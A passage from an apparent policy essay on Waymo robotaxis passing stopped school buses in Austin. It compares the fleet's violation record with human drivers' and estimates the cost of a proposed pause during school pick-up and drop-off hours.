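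Taken literally, though, "whatever the average" would also rule out human drivers, who pass stopped school buses all the time, and nobody proposes to take all of them off the road. One could object that a person with 20 such violations would lose their licence and that Waymo's software is a single driver, but that driver covers far more miles than any person. Waymo (2026) equates 220 million miles with more than 250 human lifetimes of driving, which makes its 21 million miles in Austin about 24 lifetimes and twenty-odd violations roughly one per lifetime. Whether to judge the fleet as one driver or as thousands is a normative question, and the answer changes how bad the record looks.

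Regulators rarely have to choose between tolerating a violation and suspending the whole fleet. The Austin school district asked only for a pause at pick-up and drop-off times. If that meant four hours each school day, Waymo's driving was spread evenly over the day, and Austin's share of that driving matched its share of the total, the pause would have affected about 150,000 miles a month. If human drivers had driven all those miles, there would have been about one extra injury crash every two or three months, and a serious one less than once every three years.

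That is a small but real drawback, and someone could argue that it outweighs the risk to children around the buses. But it is small enough that Waymo should have had to make that argument openly if it wanted to keep driving at those times. The car that passed the bus on 12 January was driving at 7:55 on a Monday morning.
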